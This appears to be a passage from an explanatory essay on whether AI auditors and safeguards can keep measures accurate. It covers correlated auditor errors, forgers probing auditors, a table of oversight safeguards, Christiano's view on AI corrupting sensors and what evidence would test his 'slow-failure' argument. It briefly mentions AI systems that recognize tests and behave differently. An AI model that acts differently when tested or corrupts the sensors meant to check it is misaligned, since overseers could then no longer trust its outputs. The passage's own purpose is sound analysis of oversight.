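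Several AI auditors may be little better than one if they make the same mistakes. Suppose an auditor misses 10% of 1,000 false records. A second auditor with the same error rate but unrelated weaknesses would miss only about ten of those 100 records, while a copy of the first would miss all 100. If the second auditor shared half of the first one's weaknesses, it would miss about 55, made up of 50 records it was bound to miss and 10% of the other 50.

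The difference grows when a forger can test many versions of a false record. If each new version has an independent 10% chance of fooling an auditor, a forger who can test 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding one that works. That chance falls to 18% if the record must fool two auditors with unrelated weaknesses, but stays at 88% if the two auditors are identical. Limiting how often outsiders can test the auditor may therefore matter as much as improving it.

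| Safeguard | How AI could strengthen it | How AI could weaken it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | AI screens everything and people examine the hard cases | People stop looking | At one company, AI review rose and human review fell; the effect on quality is unknown |
| Independent surveys | Software flags interviews that look invented | Cheap, consistent false interviews | Conjecture |
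| Outside investigation | Faster searches through records | Investigators rely on an AI model with the same blind spots | Conjecture |
| Unpredictable tests | More frequent and varied tests | Systems recognize tests and behave differently | Some AI models can do this; its effect on social measures is conjecture |

Christiano is fairly optimistic that checks can keep an AI system from corrupting sensors, because he thinks most ways of doing so involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognize. He expects this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

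### What would count as evidence

The software company could test the slow-failure argument by having outside engineers examine a random sample of merged changes every quarter, without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. The engineers would record serious faults and whether customers used the result. Suppose managers' bonuses depended on the number of pull requests for several years. If the number of changes that customers used and that had no serious faults grew as fast as the number of pull requests, that would be evidence against the argument. The evidence would be stronger if the company let AI do more of the work each year, and if similar tests in hospitals and police forces gave the same answer.

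A gap that kept returning after repairs, with each repair removing less of it than the last, would be evidence for the argument. The problem would be even more serious if managers knew about the gap but could not stop using the system, because competitors would overtake them or nobody remembered how to do the work.

A few successes would not show that AI-optimized measures usually stay accurate. If researchers picked five such measures at random and all five stayed accurate, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 successes out of 20, it could be as high as 14%. These limits assume that measures fail independently, but many organizations may rely on the same few AI models, so many measures could fail at once after a long run of successes.

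The successes would also come from today's AI. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* warns that methods that work on present systems may fail on far more capable ones, and compares relying on such evidence to studying human medicine by experimenting only on mice. Christiano himself predicts that corrections will work at first.

If this reasoning is taken too far, no evidence could count against the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics have no standard argument to respond to. The complaint has some force against a claim about what happens eventually. But Christiano's account suggests that repairs should become less effective as AI systems become more complex and do more of the work. If independent checks showed that repairs still removed most of each gap while AI took over much more of the economy, his defenders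 should become less confident, even if they could still say that the failure would come later.
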